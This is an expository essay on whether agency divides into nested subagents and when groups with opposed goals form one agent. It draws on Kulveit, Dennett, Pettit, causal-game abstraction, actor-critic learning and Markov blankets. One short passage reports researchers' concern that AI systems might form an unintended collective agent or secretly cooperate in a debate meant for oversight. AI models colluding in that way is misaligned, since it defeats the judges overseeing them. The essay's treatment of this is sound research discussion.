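# Agents made of agents: whether agency can be divided into nested parts, and when members with opposed goals form one coherent agent

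## What it means for an agent to be made of agents

Some agents have parts that are themselves agents. A state acts through ministries, and the ministries act through officials. An animal depends on cells that regulate themselves, and some schools of therapy treat a person's mind as a group of parts with different wants. Economists, biologists and philosophers have long studied such cases separately. Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what agents are. Researchers in this field are looking for one account that covers all these cases, but they have not yet agreed on one.

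A firm is the easiest case. Take a furniture maker with a sales department, a workshop and forty staff. Its rivals predict what it will do from its aims and beliefs. For example, they expect it to buy timber now because it wants to sell abroad and thinks timber prices will rise. Its departments can be predicted the same way. Sales wants to promise customers any table they ask for, while the workshop wants long runs of a single table because every change of pattern takes a morning. The people in the workshop have their own aims too, and one joiner would like to go home at four.

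This picture raises three questions that are easy to confuse. The first is whether a given agent divides into smaller agents, and in how many ways. The furniture maker divides into departments, but also into early and late shifts, or into the people who supported the export plan and those who opposed it. The second is what makes a group of agents count as one agent. It must take more than the presence of agents, since forty shoppers on the same escalator don't form one the way a firm's forty staff do. The third is whether a group can remain one agent when its members' goals conflict, as those of sales and the workshop do.

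Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The crowd on the escalator is easy to divide into agents, but that does not make the crowd an agent. A firm can act as one agent in spring and as two quarrelling departments by autumn, even with the same people in the same jobs.

### Agents, subagents and superagents

An *agent* is a system whose behaviour an observer can predict well by ascribing to it goals, beliefs and choices that serve those goals. This definition follows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance". In *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit*, Kulveit, who leads a complex systems research group in Prague, told Daniel Filan that "the cat is chasing the mouse", for example, is a very short description of something that would take pages to explain in physical terms.

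A *subagent* is an agent that is part of a larger agent, and a *superagent* is an agent whose parts are themselves agents. The terms describe an agent's position relative to others, so the same agent can be both. A workshop, for example, is a subagent of its firm and a superagent of the joiners who work in it. A superagent is not necessarily more powerful than its subagents. A village choir has much less influence on the world than most of its singers do.

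Because the definition rests on prediction, agency comes in degrees, and calling something an agent has to be useful. Readers raised both points in comments on Jan Kulveit's *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), an essay in the form of an edited conversation with the language model Claude. One suggested that people are fairly agent-like, and mobs, corporations and countries somewhat less so, which would call for a spectrum instead of a yes or no. Another objected that anyone can describe a single human mind as many agents, but that the description isn't very useful. This objection is fair under the definition, because a "part that wants to sleep" doesn't count as an agent if describing it predicts a person's behavior no better than describing the person as tired.

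Some theorists of biology require more than prediction. *A Matter of Time* (2026) accepts agency at the level of a collective only if the collective rebuilds the structures that sustain it, has its own standard for staying viable, and senses and controls things in ways that the agency of its parts does not fully account for. Complex joint behaviour alone would not be enough, so a firm that passes the test of prediction might still not meet these conditions.

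A *factorisation* is a division of one agent into subagents whose combination gives back the original agent. Recovering the original agent is harder than listing its parts. An organisation chart lists the furniture maker's departments, but it becomes a factorisation only with a rule that derives the firm's actual behaviour from the goals and beliefs of sales and the workshop.

### Coherence and expected utility

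An agent is *coherent* when it acts as if guided by one consistent set of preferences and beliefs. If a firm's sales department hires fitters in March and its finance department pays them to leave in April, the firm is not coherent, however sensible each department looks alone. Coherence doesn't require good aims, so a firm can coherently pursue a foolish one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* explains that the theory is about how an agent's attitudes fit together and sets aside whether its desires are good.

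The usual way to make the standard exact is expected utility. An agent assigns each possible outcome a number, its utility, and each outcome a probability, then picks the option with the highest probability-weighted total. Suppose the furniture maker can keep its old saw, worth 50 to it, or buy a new one that has a 60% chance of working well (worth 100) and a 40% chance of failing (worth 0). The new saw has an expected utility of

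0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 0 = 60,

so the firm buys it. Utility measures how much the agent cares, and it need not track money. If failure would bankrupt the firm, its owners might put failure at −50, which brings the total down to 40, and the firm then keeps the old saw. An agent that always chooses in this way is an *expected-utility maximiser*.

The *independence axiom* is one of the conditions that preferences must meet to be represented like this. It requires that a preference between two options stay the same when both are mixed with the same third option at the same odds. For example, suppose a coin flip decides whether the firm's choice of saw takes effect. If the coin lands tails, the firm gets a rented saw worth 20, whatever it chose. With failure back at 0, the new saw scores 40 and the old one 35, so their order doesn't change.

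According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), expected utility is the prevailing theory of how to choose means to one's ends. It faces four challenges: infinite or unbounded values, goods that are hard to compare, probabilities that can't be stated precisely, and aversion to risk. It does worse as a description of how people actually choose, and the encyclopedia's entry *Descriptive Decision Theory* reports many experiments since the mid-1960s that count against it. If individual people often violate the theory and still count as agents, a firm should not stop counting as one just because it sometimes violates the theory too.

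An outcome is *Pareto optimal* when no member can be made better off without making another worse off. A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of choices in which no member can gain by changing only their own choice. A Nash equilibrium may not be Pareto optimal. Suppose sales and the workshop each decide whether to share their plans. If both share, each department scores 3; if both withhold, each scores 2; if only one withholds, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. Each department scores higher by withholding, whatever the other does, so the only equilibrium is for both to withhold, even though both would score higher if they both shared. Pareto optimality is also a weak standard, because the unequal outcome of 4 and 1 meets it too.

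Two players can each act as an agent without forming one agent together. A commenter on Kulveit's essay illustrated this with a toy model, which the commenter called "extremely simplistic", in which two players each choose heads, tails or the toss of a fair coin. A decision counts as intended if some beliefs and utilities would make it the single best option. Suppose both players toss. Each player's toss counts as intended, because the player may be trying to match an opponent who would foresee and counter any definite choice. Tossing then wins half the time, while choosing heads or tails always loses. The pair's joint decision, however, does not count as intended. Two tosses give each of the four possible results a probability of one quarter, so the pair's expected utility is the average of the four results' utilities. An average never exceeds the largest of its numbers, so some definite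 pair of choices is always at least as good as tossing. If both players had chosen heads, the pair's decision would have counted as intended, since one can suppose that the pair valued that result above the rest.

So two agents can each act with intent while nothing they do together counts as intended. This conclusion depends on calculating expected utility only from the sides shown. When two people toss a coin as a fair way to settle a dispute, they value the toss itself, which the model leaves out.

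### What a good factorisation would need

The word "factorisation" comes from arithmetic, and the comparison helps in deciding what to require of a factorisation of agents. The number 60 is 4 × 15, and also 2 × 2 × 3 × 5. Every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in only one way, apart from their order. The factors of 60 are themselves numbers. Replacing 15 with 3 × 5 uses the same multiplication that joined 15 to 4, and the product is still 60.

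For agents, we would want the corresponding properties: a division exists, it is unique, the parts are themselves agents, and the same operation combines parts at every level. None of these is guaranteed. We first have to choose the operation, since dividing 60 into a sum, such as 45 + 15, is different from dividing it into a product. We also have to rule out trivial divisions, such as 60 = 1 × 60, or a firm divided into itself and a department that does nothing.

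Once someone specifies how agents combine, the wishes become claims that can be proved or refuted. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, represent an agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, with more probability on the outcomes that the agent favours. They combine agents by a *logarithmic pool*, which raises each member's probability for an outcome to the power of that member's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales so that the totals sum to one. Under this rule, an agent can always be divided into any number of parts from two upwards, with every part different from the whole and from the other parts, so the division is not unique. Each part is also a distribution, so it can be split further, and the whole stays the same if the part's weight is shared suitably among the pieces.

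The comparison with numbers doesn't cover whether a member gains by joining a group, since 3 can't gain or lose when 15 is combined with 4. Lee and colleagues also study this question, judging the group's distribution by the member's own standard. They prove that an agent can gain by joining while one of its subagents loses. For example, a sales department might benefit from a merger that leaves its regional team worse off.

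The abundance of divisions also raises the practical worry that some of them may not be useful. A commenter on the founding announcement of Kulveit's group, the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group, notes that a three-layer neural network can be called one agent or three agents passing messages, and that the choice makes no difference to how it learns. The choice starts to matter only if the layers specialise and come to pursue different things. Similarly, the furniture maker's staff can be divided by month of birth, but "the March group" has no aims that would help anyone predict what it does. Lee and colleagues' theorems do not require the parts to correspond to anything that a person could interpret or locate inside a trained network.

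The requirement that the parts be agents has a longer history. Marvin Minsky's *The Society of Mind* (1986) described a mind as made of many small agents. The smallest are simple processes with no minds of their own, and many would not be agents in the sense used here. Richard Ngo's recent proposal of coalitional agency is stricter, since it treats the parts at each level as agents that cooperate and compete. It is an open question whether this division ends in agents that cannot be divided into further agents, as factoring ends in primes.

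### Relations between whole and part

A formula that rebuilds the whole from its parts still leaves out much of what goes on between them. In November 2024 Kulveit set three demands for a theory of agents within agents:

- Objects at different levels must be of the same type. If agents vote and the outcome is a contract, the theory has changed the subject halfway up, because a contract is not an agent.
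- The theory must be expressive enough for real situations, including conflicts between levels and cases where a superagent gains agency at its subagents' expense.
- The objects must represent intentions, meaning something like goals and beliefs.

A theory that meets the first demand is *scale-free*, meaning it describes the parts and the whole with the same kind of object. A commenter on Kulveit's essay added that "hierarchical" is a weaker word, since a theory with three layers doing three different jobs is hierarchical without being scale-free. Another commenter doubted that the demand is wise, since in physics the rules that hold for small parts often fail to hold for the large system, and the same may be true of agents. The demand is best read as a hypothesis that the same kind of description works for both parts and wholes, which could be wrong.

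The demands rest on a contrast that the Alignment of Complex Systems Research Group drew in 2022 between "horizontal" relations, which hold between agents on one level, such as two firms or two people, and "vertical" relations, which hold between a composite agent and its parts. Game theory mostly describes horizontal relations, and it has exact concepts for threats, cooperation and betrayal. The group found nothing comparable for vertical relations. Its example is a team in conflict with the company it belongs to. Both are superagents made up of individual staff, and they fight partly over those people's loyalty.

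Existing theories cover parts of this. Social choice theory studies how individual preferences combine into a collective one, so it describes only the members' influence on the group. Kulveit told Filan that it gives no easy way to write down what it means for a corporation to want more loyal employees. In models of a market and its traders, influence runs both ways, but the traders can do little except buy and sell. Cartesian frames, a formalism by the mathematician Scott Garrabrant for dividing an agent from its environment, represent what an agent can do but not what it wants.

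Cults are the hardest case that Kulveit raised with Filan. A cult takes agency from its members, who come to resemble executors of the group's strategy, yet would approve if asked. Their goals match the cult's almost perfectly, so a cult would score very well under a theory that measures only how far goals agree. Members of a well-functioning family also care about the whole, but the family leaves them able to do more. To tell a cult from such a family, a theory has to account for how the members' goals came to match the group's.

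The logarithmic pool meets the first of Kulveit's demands, and also the third if we accept a probability distribution as a substitute for goals. It falls short on expressive power. Lee and colleagues analyse an agent at a single moment and compute the whole from its parts, so their model can't represent a whole that influences its parts over time, as a cult influences a recruit.

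## When a group counts as one agent

It follows from the definition of an agent that a group is one agent if ascribing goals and beliefs to the group itself predicts what it does. Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) describes how to make such predictions. The observer treats the system as rational and works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and what it ought to want. The observer then predicts that the system will pursue what it wants, based on what it believes.

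Dennett compares this intentional stance with two other ways of predicting. A cook who predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner takes the physical stance, which relies on what a thing is made of and the laws of physics. Someone who looks at an alarm clock and predicts when it will ring takes the design stance, which assumes that a thing will work as designed, whatever is inside it.

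We can predict a lot of what a firm does from the design stance. If the furniture maker's finance department pays suppliers on the last Friday of each month, a supplier can use that rule alone to work out when the money will come, and saying that the firm "wants" to pay on a Friday doesn't improve the prediction. Attributing goals and beliefs to the firm becomes useful when no rule covers the situation. If the price of oak doubles overnight and the firm has no procedure for that, its rivals have to ask what it is trying to achieve and what it knows in order to predict its response.

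The test is easy to pass. Dennett applies the stance to thermostats, clams and even lightning, which an electrician described to him as wanting the best way to ground but sometimes getting tricked into a second-best path. So it is more useful to compare the description of a group as an agent with the next best description, which is usually a list of what the members want. The philosopher John Searle gave the example of people in a park who run under a gazebo when it starts to rain. "The crowd wanted to stay dry" predicts the running, but so does "each of them wanted to stay dry", so attributing a goal to the crowd adds nothing.

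Dennett's rule for ascribing beliefs also works less well for groups. Under the rule, an observer credits a system with every truth that bears on its interests and that its experience has made available. This works for a person who watched a gun being loaded, because we assume that person knows it is loaded. But a firm may not act on what one of its members saw. If a joiner notices woodworm in the timber store and tells no one, an observer following the rule would credit the firm with a belief that its buyers don't have. To ascribe beliefs more accurately, the observer has to find out who talks to whom, which is knowledge of the firm's design.

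Another question is whether agency is real or only depends on the observer. In Dennett's earlier *Intentional Systems* (1971), a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to explain and predict it. Yet he also holds that beliefs are objective. In a passage reproduced in Lancaster University's *The intentional stance*, he contrasts a Martian who charts physical paths with an Earthling who predicts from beliefs and desires. The Earthling relies on patterns that impose themselves "not quite inexorably but with great vigor" and that persist through disturbances. Firms have similar patterns. A furniture maker may still be selling abroad next year, as its rivals expected, even if three joiners leave and its timber merchant goes bankrupt.

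### Groups that can make commitments

In *How to Tell if a Group Is an Agent* (2014), the philosopher Philip Pettit distinguishes how a system deals with its impersonal surroundings from how it deals with other persons. Either may help to show that a human being is an agent, but he argues that only a group's dealings with others can establish its agency in practice. A timber merchant who sells to the furniture maker on credit, for example, treats the firm as able to make a promise. If the payment is late, the merchant complains to the firm, gets an apology and a new date, and holds the firm to it. Pettit claims that all the group agents we recognise can make contracts and commitments in this way.

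The two approaches give different results for an ant colony. Harvester ants lay chemical trails that strengthen when foragers find food. The colony adapts if someone moves the food, and finds another path if someone blocks one. We can therefore predict its behavior quite well by ascribing a goal to it, but nobody can bargain with it. Pettit's evidence identifies groups that can have obligations, which matters for law and politics, but it is too narrow for a theory that also has to cover cells and insects.

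Pettit and the philosopher Christian List gave a broader account in their book *Group Agency* (2011). A group is an agent if it has states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like things to be, and a way of acting on the two together. The group's attitudes can't change unless some member's attitudes change, but they don't have to match what most members think. Majority votes on connected questions can contradict each other, so to keep its views consistent, a group may have to adopt one that most of its members reject.

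Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, rejects three versions of the idea that group agents are fictions, by which he means fronts for individual agents. Some companies are fronts. If one owner makes every decision, "the company wants to expand" is just a way of talking about the owner. But a committee can settle on a view that none of its members would have chosen alone, and then there is no individual for it to be a front for, which is the best reason to think that group agents are real.

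Pettit (2023) divides group agency into five elements. The group pursues its purposes flexibly, its members acquiesce, they authorise a voice to speak for it, they construct that voice, and the group can commit itself. The last element also helps with prediction, because a firm that keeps its promises is easier to predict.

Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, finds a puzzle in how such a group could begin. On Pettit's account, individuals become a group agent by undertaking to reason together. The collective itself seems to have to take this step, and it's hard to see how it could do so without already being an agent. One possible answer is that the founders take the step separately, each agreeing to follow the group's decisions if the others do. If agency comes in degrees, the group also doesn't have to start acting at a single moment.

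### When a joint choice shows intent

The alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy invented the toy model of heads, tails and coin tosses, which turns the predictive test into a mathematical condition. In the model, two players can each toss with intent while the pair has none. Each decision, in each possible state of the world, leads to a lottery, which assigns a probability to every outcome. The belief that makes a decision the unique best choice may depend on the decision itself, so an agent can expect the world to react to what it does.

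If the world has only one possible state, beliefs make no difference and the condition becomes geometric. We can draw each available lottery as a point, and these points and all their mixtures form a solid shape. A decision can be the unique best choice only if its lottery is an *exposed point* of that shape.

Suppose a square card on a table represents the available lotteries, and a ruler slides towards it from outside. If the ruler is at an angle to the sides, it first touches a single corner, so the corners are exposed points. If it is parallel to a side, it touches the whole side at once. The ruler can't touch only the middle of a side, so that point isn't exposed, and it can't reach the centre without crossing part of the card. The utility function sets the ruler's angle, and the points the ruler touches first are the best lotteries.

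The two players have four possible outcomes, so the shape is a pyramid with four corners, one for each definite pair of choices. If both players toss a coin, their joint decision is at the centre. If one picks heads and the other tosses, it is halfway along an edge and shows no intent either. Its expected utility is the average of the utilities at the two ends of that edge, so at least one end is as good.

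This result doesn't apply to a single player, who can have beliefs about the other player, whereas the pair has nothing outside it to have beliefs about. Suppose we add a third player who foresees any definite choice and tries to predict the outcome, and the pair wins if the prediction is wrong. The pair always loses if both players make definite choices, wins half the time if one of them tosses a coin instead, and wins three quarters of the time if both do. The double toss is now the pair's unique best choice, so it shows collective intent, even though the two players act exactly as before. Whether a group counts as one agent therefore depends on how much of the world the model includes.

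The model's standard for collective intent is also very easy to meet when choices are definite. Two strangers in different cities who both happen to pick heads meet it, because we can treat them as one agent that values that result above the others. A single choice fits too many goals to show that a group has one, so we need to know how the group's choice would change if its circumstances did.

### Causal games and their summaries

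Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026), in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, build such changes into the definition. They start from a *causal game*, a diagram of a strategic situation with nodes for decisions, chance events and utilities, and arrows that show what depends on what. Each node also has a *mechanism variable*, which fixes how the node gets its value. For example, the mechanism for the number of tables the workshop makes this week is the workshop's rule for choosing that number, and the mechanism for the weather is the chance of rain.

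Mechanisms can depend on each other in a circle. Suppose two people want to spend the evening together, but one prefers the opera and the other prefers football. Each person's best strategy depends on the other's, so a solution is a pair of strategies in which each is a best response to the other. The game has three such pairs, called Nash equilibria: both go to the opera, both go to the football, or each goes to their own favourite with probability 2/3.

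In this framework, an agent is a mechanism that responds rationally to some utility function, no matter how the other mechanisms change. The usual standard of rationality is *best response*, which means picking a strategy with the highest expected utility given what the others do.

Without a further condition, everything would count as an agent. If we give a stone a utility function that scores every outcome 0, lying still is a best response, because nothing scores higher. This description is never wrong, but it predicts nothing. Jørgensen and colleagues therefore call an agent *non-trivial* only if, given the same immediate inputs, it behaves differently under at least two settings of the other mechanisms. The stone fails this test, and so does a weathercock, because it always responds to the wind in the same way.

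This condition rules out things that don't adapt, but it allows constant utility functions. A clerk who switches to an arbitrary new filing system whenever the rent goes up meets the condition, because the clerk's behaviour changes and any choice is a best response to a utility of 0 everywhere. For the description to predict anything, the utility function must also make some responses worse than others.

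The framework then needs a test of whether a simple, high-level model of the group faithfully summarizes a detailed, low-level one. The low-level model has a variable for each member, and the high-level model has one for the group. To connect them, we specify which members the group variable covers, how their choices translate into a group choice, and how changes to their mechanisms translate into changes to the group's mechanism.

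The high-level model is a valid *abstraction* if two procedures give the same probabilities. In the first, we change something at the low level, let the members settle into an equilibrium and translate the result. In the second, we translate the change first and apply it to the high-level model. These probabilities must match for every change that the translation covers, and also when we change nothing. The abstraction is *strong* if every possible change to the high-level model corresponds to some change at the low level. A group is a collective agent if a valid abstraction represents it with a single variable that is itself an agent.

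Members who share a goal don't always count as one agent. Suppose two colleagues each choose plan A or plan B, and each gets a utility of 1 if both choose A, 2 if both choose B, and 0 if they differ. Both choosing A is an equilibrium, because neither gains by switching alone, and so is both choosing B. A single agent who controlled both choices would always pick B. The detailed model with two agents therefore has two solutions, while the summary with one agent has only one, so the summary is not faithful.

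Whether the pair counts as one agent depends on the standard of rationality. Jørgensen and colleagues define *first mover rationality*, under which each member chooses assuming the other will adapt. Both members then pick B, and the pair counts as one agent. Team reasoning, in which members ask what the group should do, would have the same effect here.

### Ruling out a collective agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove (Proposition 16) that a group variable is not a non-trivial agent if it combines only parts with *independent* mechanisms, meaning mechanisms that never respond to changes in other mechanisms. Vending machines are independent in this sense if each gives out a small drink for a £1 coin and a large drink for a £2 coin, whatever happens elsewhere. The proposition applies to strong abstractions that keep all the different inputs to the group's decision distinct.

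The proof starts with any two settings of the group's surroundings in the high-level model. Because the abstraction is strong, each setting results from some low-level change. The parts respond to their inputs in the same way under both, so the group does too. A non-trivial agent would have to respond differently to the two settings in at least one such pair.

The summary has to keep inputs apart because otherwise a group can seem to change its policy when none of its members has. Suppose the summary records both kinds of coin as "a coin". If customers start to carry more £2 coins, the row gives out more large drinks per coin, even though each machine still responds to each kind of coin as it did before.

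Few interesting groups meet the condition, because people, animals and learning programs adapt to each other. Jørgensen and colleagues worry that simple AI systems might unintentionally form a collective agent with goals that no individual system has. They suggest that results of this kind could help show that two AI systems arguing against each other before a judge aren't secretly cooperating. But if each system's training responds to the other's strategy, Proposition 16 doesn't apply.

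### Two programs that together pursue a reward

The framework works best on a pair of learning programs, the actor and the critic in *actor-critic* methods, which learn from rewards. The critic tries to predict accurately how much reward each action will bring, and the actor tries to choose actions for which the critic predicts a high reward. The whole system seems to aim at the reward itself, although neither program does.

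Jørgensen and colleagues prove that this impression is correct in a small version with two actions and one step. Each action leads to one of two states with some probability, and each state pays a reward with some probability. For example, suppose action 1 leads to the good state 70% of the time and action 0 leads there 20% of the time. The good state pays a reward 90% of the time and the bad state 10%. The best possible critic predicts

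0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66

for action 1, and

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26

for action 0, so the actor chooses action 1. If someone swaps the rewards of the two states, the predictions become 0.34 and 0.74, and the actor moves to action 0.

The high-level model leaves out the critic and has one agent that picks the action with the highest expected reward. This agent makes the same choice as the pair for every combination of probabilities. The abstraction is exact and strong, and the pair counts as one agent whose utility is the reward.

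Zachary Kenton and colleagues suggested this single-agent picture in 2023 but gave no argument for it. The proof provides one, and it also explains why the system as a whole can have an incentive that neither program appears to have. A standard graphical rule, designed for diagrams with one agent, suggests that neither program has an incentive to influence the state. But the system does, because the state determines the reward, and the high-level model represents that incentive.

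The proof depends on a perfect critic. If the critic kept its old predictions after the swap, the actor would stay with action 1, and the pair would no longer act as if it wanted the reward. The high-level model also has no variable for the critic, so we can't use it to predict what would happen if someone tampered with the critic's predictions.

### Five countries and three voting rules

Most groups will fit a single-agent model only roughly. Jørgensen and colleagues measure how roughly in a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

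a × q − b × q² − d × Q²,

where q is the pollution of the citizen's own country and Q is the world total. The numbers a, b and d vary between citizens. They capture how much a citizen gains from local pollution, how quickly that gain tails off, and how much world pollution hurts.

The researchers then lower the citizens' values of a by different amounts, as a tax or a campaign might, and compute the equilibrium that results when every citizen of every country is a player. The high-level model has only five players, the countries, each with a utility function of the same form but with its own numbers A, B and D. A country that maximises this function chooses

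q = A/(2B) − (D/B) × Q.

To fit the model, the researchers need two ratios for each country. They estimate D/B, which measures how strongly the country reacts to world pollution, from changes that affect only the citizens of other countries. They then train a neural network to estimate A/B from the changes to all the citizens. They train it on 1,000 random sets of changes, test it on 500 others, and compare its predictions with a baseline that always predicts no change in pollution levels.

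The countries use three different voting rules. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves rule, citizens report their utility functions and the option with the highest total wins. Each citizen then pays the amount by which their report has left the others worse off, which makes honest reporting their best strategy. Suppose three neighbours are choosing between a tree and a bench for their street. The tree is worth £10 to Ann, while the bench is worth £6 to Ben and £3 to Cal, so the tree wins by 10 to 9. Without Ann, Ben and Cal would have had a bench worth £9 to them, so Ann pays £9 and ends up £1 ahead. Ben and Cal haven't changed the result, so they pay nothing.

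None of the three can gain by lying alone. If Ann exaggerates, her charge stays the same, because it depends only on what the others report. If she claims less than £9, she loses the tree and her £1 gain. If Ben claims £8, the bench wins 11 to 10, but he owes £7 for a bench worth £6 to him.

The general reason is that a member ends up with their own value for the chosen option, plus the others' reported values for it, minus an amount the member can't affect. When the member reports honestly, the rule picks the option that maximises the sum of the first two, which is the only part the member can affect. Economists call a rule *incentive-compatible* when each member does best by reporting truthfully.

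Two members acting together can still beat this rule, even though neither could alone. If Ben and Cal both claim £20, the bench wins by 40 to 10 and neither pays anything, because it would have won even if one of them had claimed nothing. The money also has to go outside the group. If Ben received part of Ann's payment, he could profit by claiming £6.90 to raise her charge.

Under *median voting*, each country adopts the median of the pollution levels its citizens vote for. Since the countries react to each other, the calculation starts with all pollution levels at zero and updates the votes until the levels stop changing. Under *random dictator*, a lottery picks one citizen in each country, and the five dictators' utility functions determine the result.

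The average errors, added up over the five countries, were as follows:

| | Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | Median | Random dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the five-agent model | 0.062 | 0.142 | 5.077 |
| Error of the baseline | 1.254 | 1.248 | 4.645 |
| Improvement on the baseline | 95.0% | 88.6% | −9.3% |

If every citizen had the middle value of each sampled range, world pollution before any change would be about 8.3. The error is less than 1% of that total for Vickrey-Clarke-Groves and about 60% for random dictator.

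The result for Vickrey-Clarke-Groves was certain in advance because the sum of utility functions of this form has the same form. Each country therefore acts exactly like one agent whose A, B and D are the totals for its citizens, and the remaining error comes from the neural network. This makes the rule a useful check on the method, but the result isn't evidence about whether real countries behave like agents. Jørgensen and colleagues call the rule unrealistic and present the whole simulation as a proof of concept.

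Median voting is more informative, since nothing guarantees that a country run by its median voter has a utility function of this form. Still, the test is easier to pass than it looks. We can rearrange the formula for a country's choice as

A/B = 2 × (q + (D/B) × Q).

For any pollution levels a voting rule produces, and any value we choose for D/B, this equation gives a value of A/B that reproduces those levels exactly. The network takes the changes to all 1,000 citizens as input and can output any value, so it could in principle fit any rule whose results depend on those changes in a regular way, including one under which the countries aren't pursuing anything. The low error therefore shows that the results of median voting are predictable, but not that the countries are agents. A harder test would make each country's ascribed goal depend only on its own citizens, then check whether that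 goal predicts how the country responds to changes abroad.

Random dictator's baseline error is almost four times that of the other rules, although the citizens are the same, so most of the error comes from the lottery. The network has no information about who the dictators will be. After each draw, a country does what an agent with the dictator's utility function would do. But it has no goal that lasts from one draw to the next, so a neighbour that signed a treaty with it would have the same trouble predicting its actions. Pettit's interest in commitment and the predictive test therefore both count against treating the country as one agent across draws.

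### Passing without acting together

Every test of this kind depends on a choice of description. An economist can describe an ant colony as a market in which strong trails work like high prices. A biologist can describe it as one organism, and a cognitive scientist as a system that stores information in its trails. Each description predicts some things well. David Abel and colleagues at Google DeepMind argued in 2025 that agency in general depends on the frame of reference. Jørgensen and colleagues partly agree, since they let context determine which translations between levels are reasonable. Two observers who choose different translations can therefore disagree about whether a group is one agent, and the mathematics doesn't determine which is right.

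The definition also includes groups whose members have nothing to do with each other. If there is room for all forty shoppers on the escalator, no shopper's choice affects another's. Each rides to the floor that sells what they want, and if the shop moves its shoes to the third floor, the people who want shoes go there. A single agent whose utility is the sum of theirs would make the same forty choices as the shoppers in all circumstances, because the sum is highest when each shopper gets their own best option. The abstraction is exact and the behaviour adapts, so the shoppers count as a non-trivial collective agent. Yet Jørgensen and colleagues introduce collective agency by contrasting a synchronised team with a random assortment of individuals going their own ways.

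Many philosophers would exclude the shoppers because they don't intend to do anything together. The survey *Group Agency*, which shares its title with List and Pettit's book, reports that most scholars require a group agent to have a group intention, while List and Pettit think a group agent can sometimes form without a joint intention. Jørgensen and colleagues look only at behaviour. They want to be able to count a school of fish that avoids a predator, and a market whose buyers and sellers have different objectives. Requiring a shared intention would probably exclude both.

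We can exclude the shoppers without asking about intentions by looking at cases where the best choice for each member differs from the best choice for the group. The sales department and the workshop face such a choice when they decide whether to share their plans. If both share, although each would score higher by withholding, the firm does what a single agent would do if its utility were the sum of theirs. We would have expected them to withhold based on their separate scores. The shoppers never face such a choice, so we can't tell from their behaviour whether they are one agent or forty.

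## Finding nested agents by their statistical boundaries

Causal abstraction can be used to check whether a group is an agent only after someone has named the group. Some researchers prefer to find agents in the data, without deciding in advance which parts belong together. They record how the small parts of a system change over time and look for a boundary between an inside and an outside. In *The Information Theory of Individuality*, Krakauer, Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) imagine visitors to another planet trying to identify the individuals there while knowing almost nothing about the local forms of life.

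### Markov blankets

A *Markov blanket* is a set of variables that statistically separates the inside of a system from the outside. Once we know the state of the blanket, we can't learn anything more about the inside by observing the outside, or vice versa.

The smallest example is a chain of three variables. Suppose demand for the furniture maker's tables affects its order book, and the order book affects whether the workshop runs a late shift. The order book is full in 90% of the weeks when demand is high and in 10% of the weeks when it is low. The workshop looks only at the order book, and runs a late shift in 90% of the weeks when it is full and 10% of the weeks when it is not. If we know only that demand is high, the chance of a late shift is

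0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82.

If demand is low, the chance is 0.18, so we learn a lot about the shift from knowing demand. But once we know the order book is full, the chance is 0.9 whatever the demand. The order book is therefore a blanket between the workshop and its market.

Influence usually runs in both directions, so theorists divide a blanket into *sensory* states, which carry influence inwards, and *active* states, which carry it outwards. The workshop's order book is sensory, like an animal's sense organs, and its deliveries are active, like an animal's muscles.

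Blankets are easy to find. In a causal diagram, a variable's blanket consists of its direct causes, its direct effects and the other direct causes of those effects. Any set of variables has a blanket defined in the same way, even an arbitrary set such as the variables describing staff born in March. We therefore can't identify the agents in a system just by checking which sets of variables have blankets. We would need a further condition, such as requiring that a few variables screen off many others.

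### Goals as predictions that action makes true

The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others developed *active inference*, the theory that connects blankets to agents. As Kulveit explained it to Filan, the brain constantly predicts sensory input, and the senses send back only the errors. Someone who expects to be holding a cup of tea, but isn't, can remove the error by dropping the expectation or picking up the cup. In this theory, a goal is a prediction that a person holds so firmly that they act to make it true.

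Evolution fixed some of these predictions, such as the one about body temperature. A person who gets cold can't change this prediction, so they act to get warm. They also learn to expect to wear a sweater outdoors, and this expectation works as a goal too. Without any fixed predictions, Kulveit says, the system would mostly try to make its surroundings more predictable, which is not enough to keep an animal alive.

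Filan objected that beliefs and desires work in opposite directions, since we change our beliefs to fit the world and change the world to fit our desires. Kulveit answered that the brain can use the same kind of inference for both. For example, it can infer what its muscles are most likely to be doing now, given that the hand will be holding a cup in a few seconds, and this inference moves the hand.

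The mathematics measures how unexpected an observation is by its *surprise*, the negative logarithm of its probability. In bits, an observation with a probability of 1/2 has a surprise of 1, and one with a probability of 1/8 has a surprise of 3. The brain usually can't calculate surprise directly, so the theory uses a quantity called *free energy*:

free energy = surprise + gap,

where the gap measures how far the current beliefs are from the best beliefs, given the observation. The gap is never negative, so free energy is never less than surprise. Perception lowers free energy by closing the gap. Action lowers it by bringing about observations that are less surprising.

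Kulveit considers it fairly uncontroversial among neuroscientists that the brain predicts its inputs, but more controversial that the same machinery drives action. He is unsure about attempts to extend the theory to all living things. One of the boldest is *Life as we know it* (Friston, 2013), which gives what Friston calls a heuristic proof about randomly changing systems in which the share of time spent in each state settles down in the long run. He argues that if such a system has a Markov blanket, its inside will appear to model the world and act on it to preserve itself. If he is right, finding a blanket in such a system means finding something we can describe as an agent.

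### Blankets within blankets

Kirchhoff, Parr and colleagues claim in *The Markov blankets of life* (2018) that blankets nest. Each cell has one, and so does each tissue, each organ and the whole organism. A large blanket and its inside consist of smaller blankets and their insides, so the theory describes every level with the same kind of object, as Kulveit's first demand requires. The outermost blanket can extend beyond the skin to include parts of the local environment.

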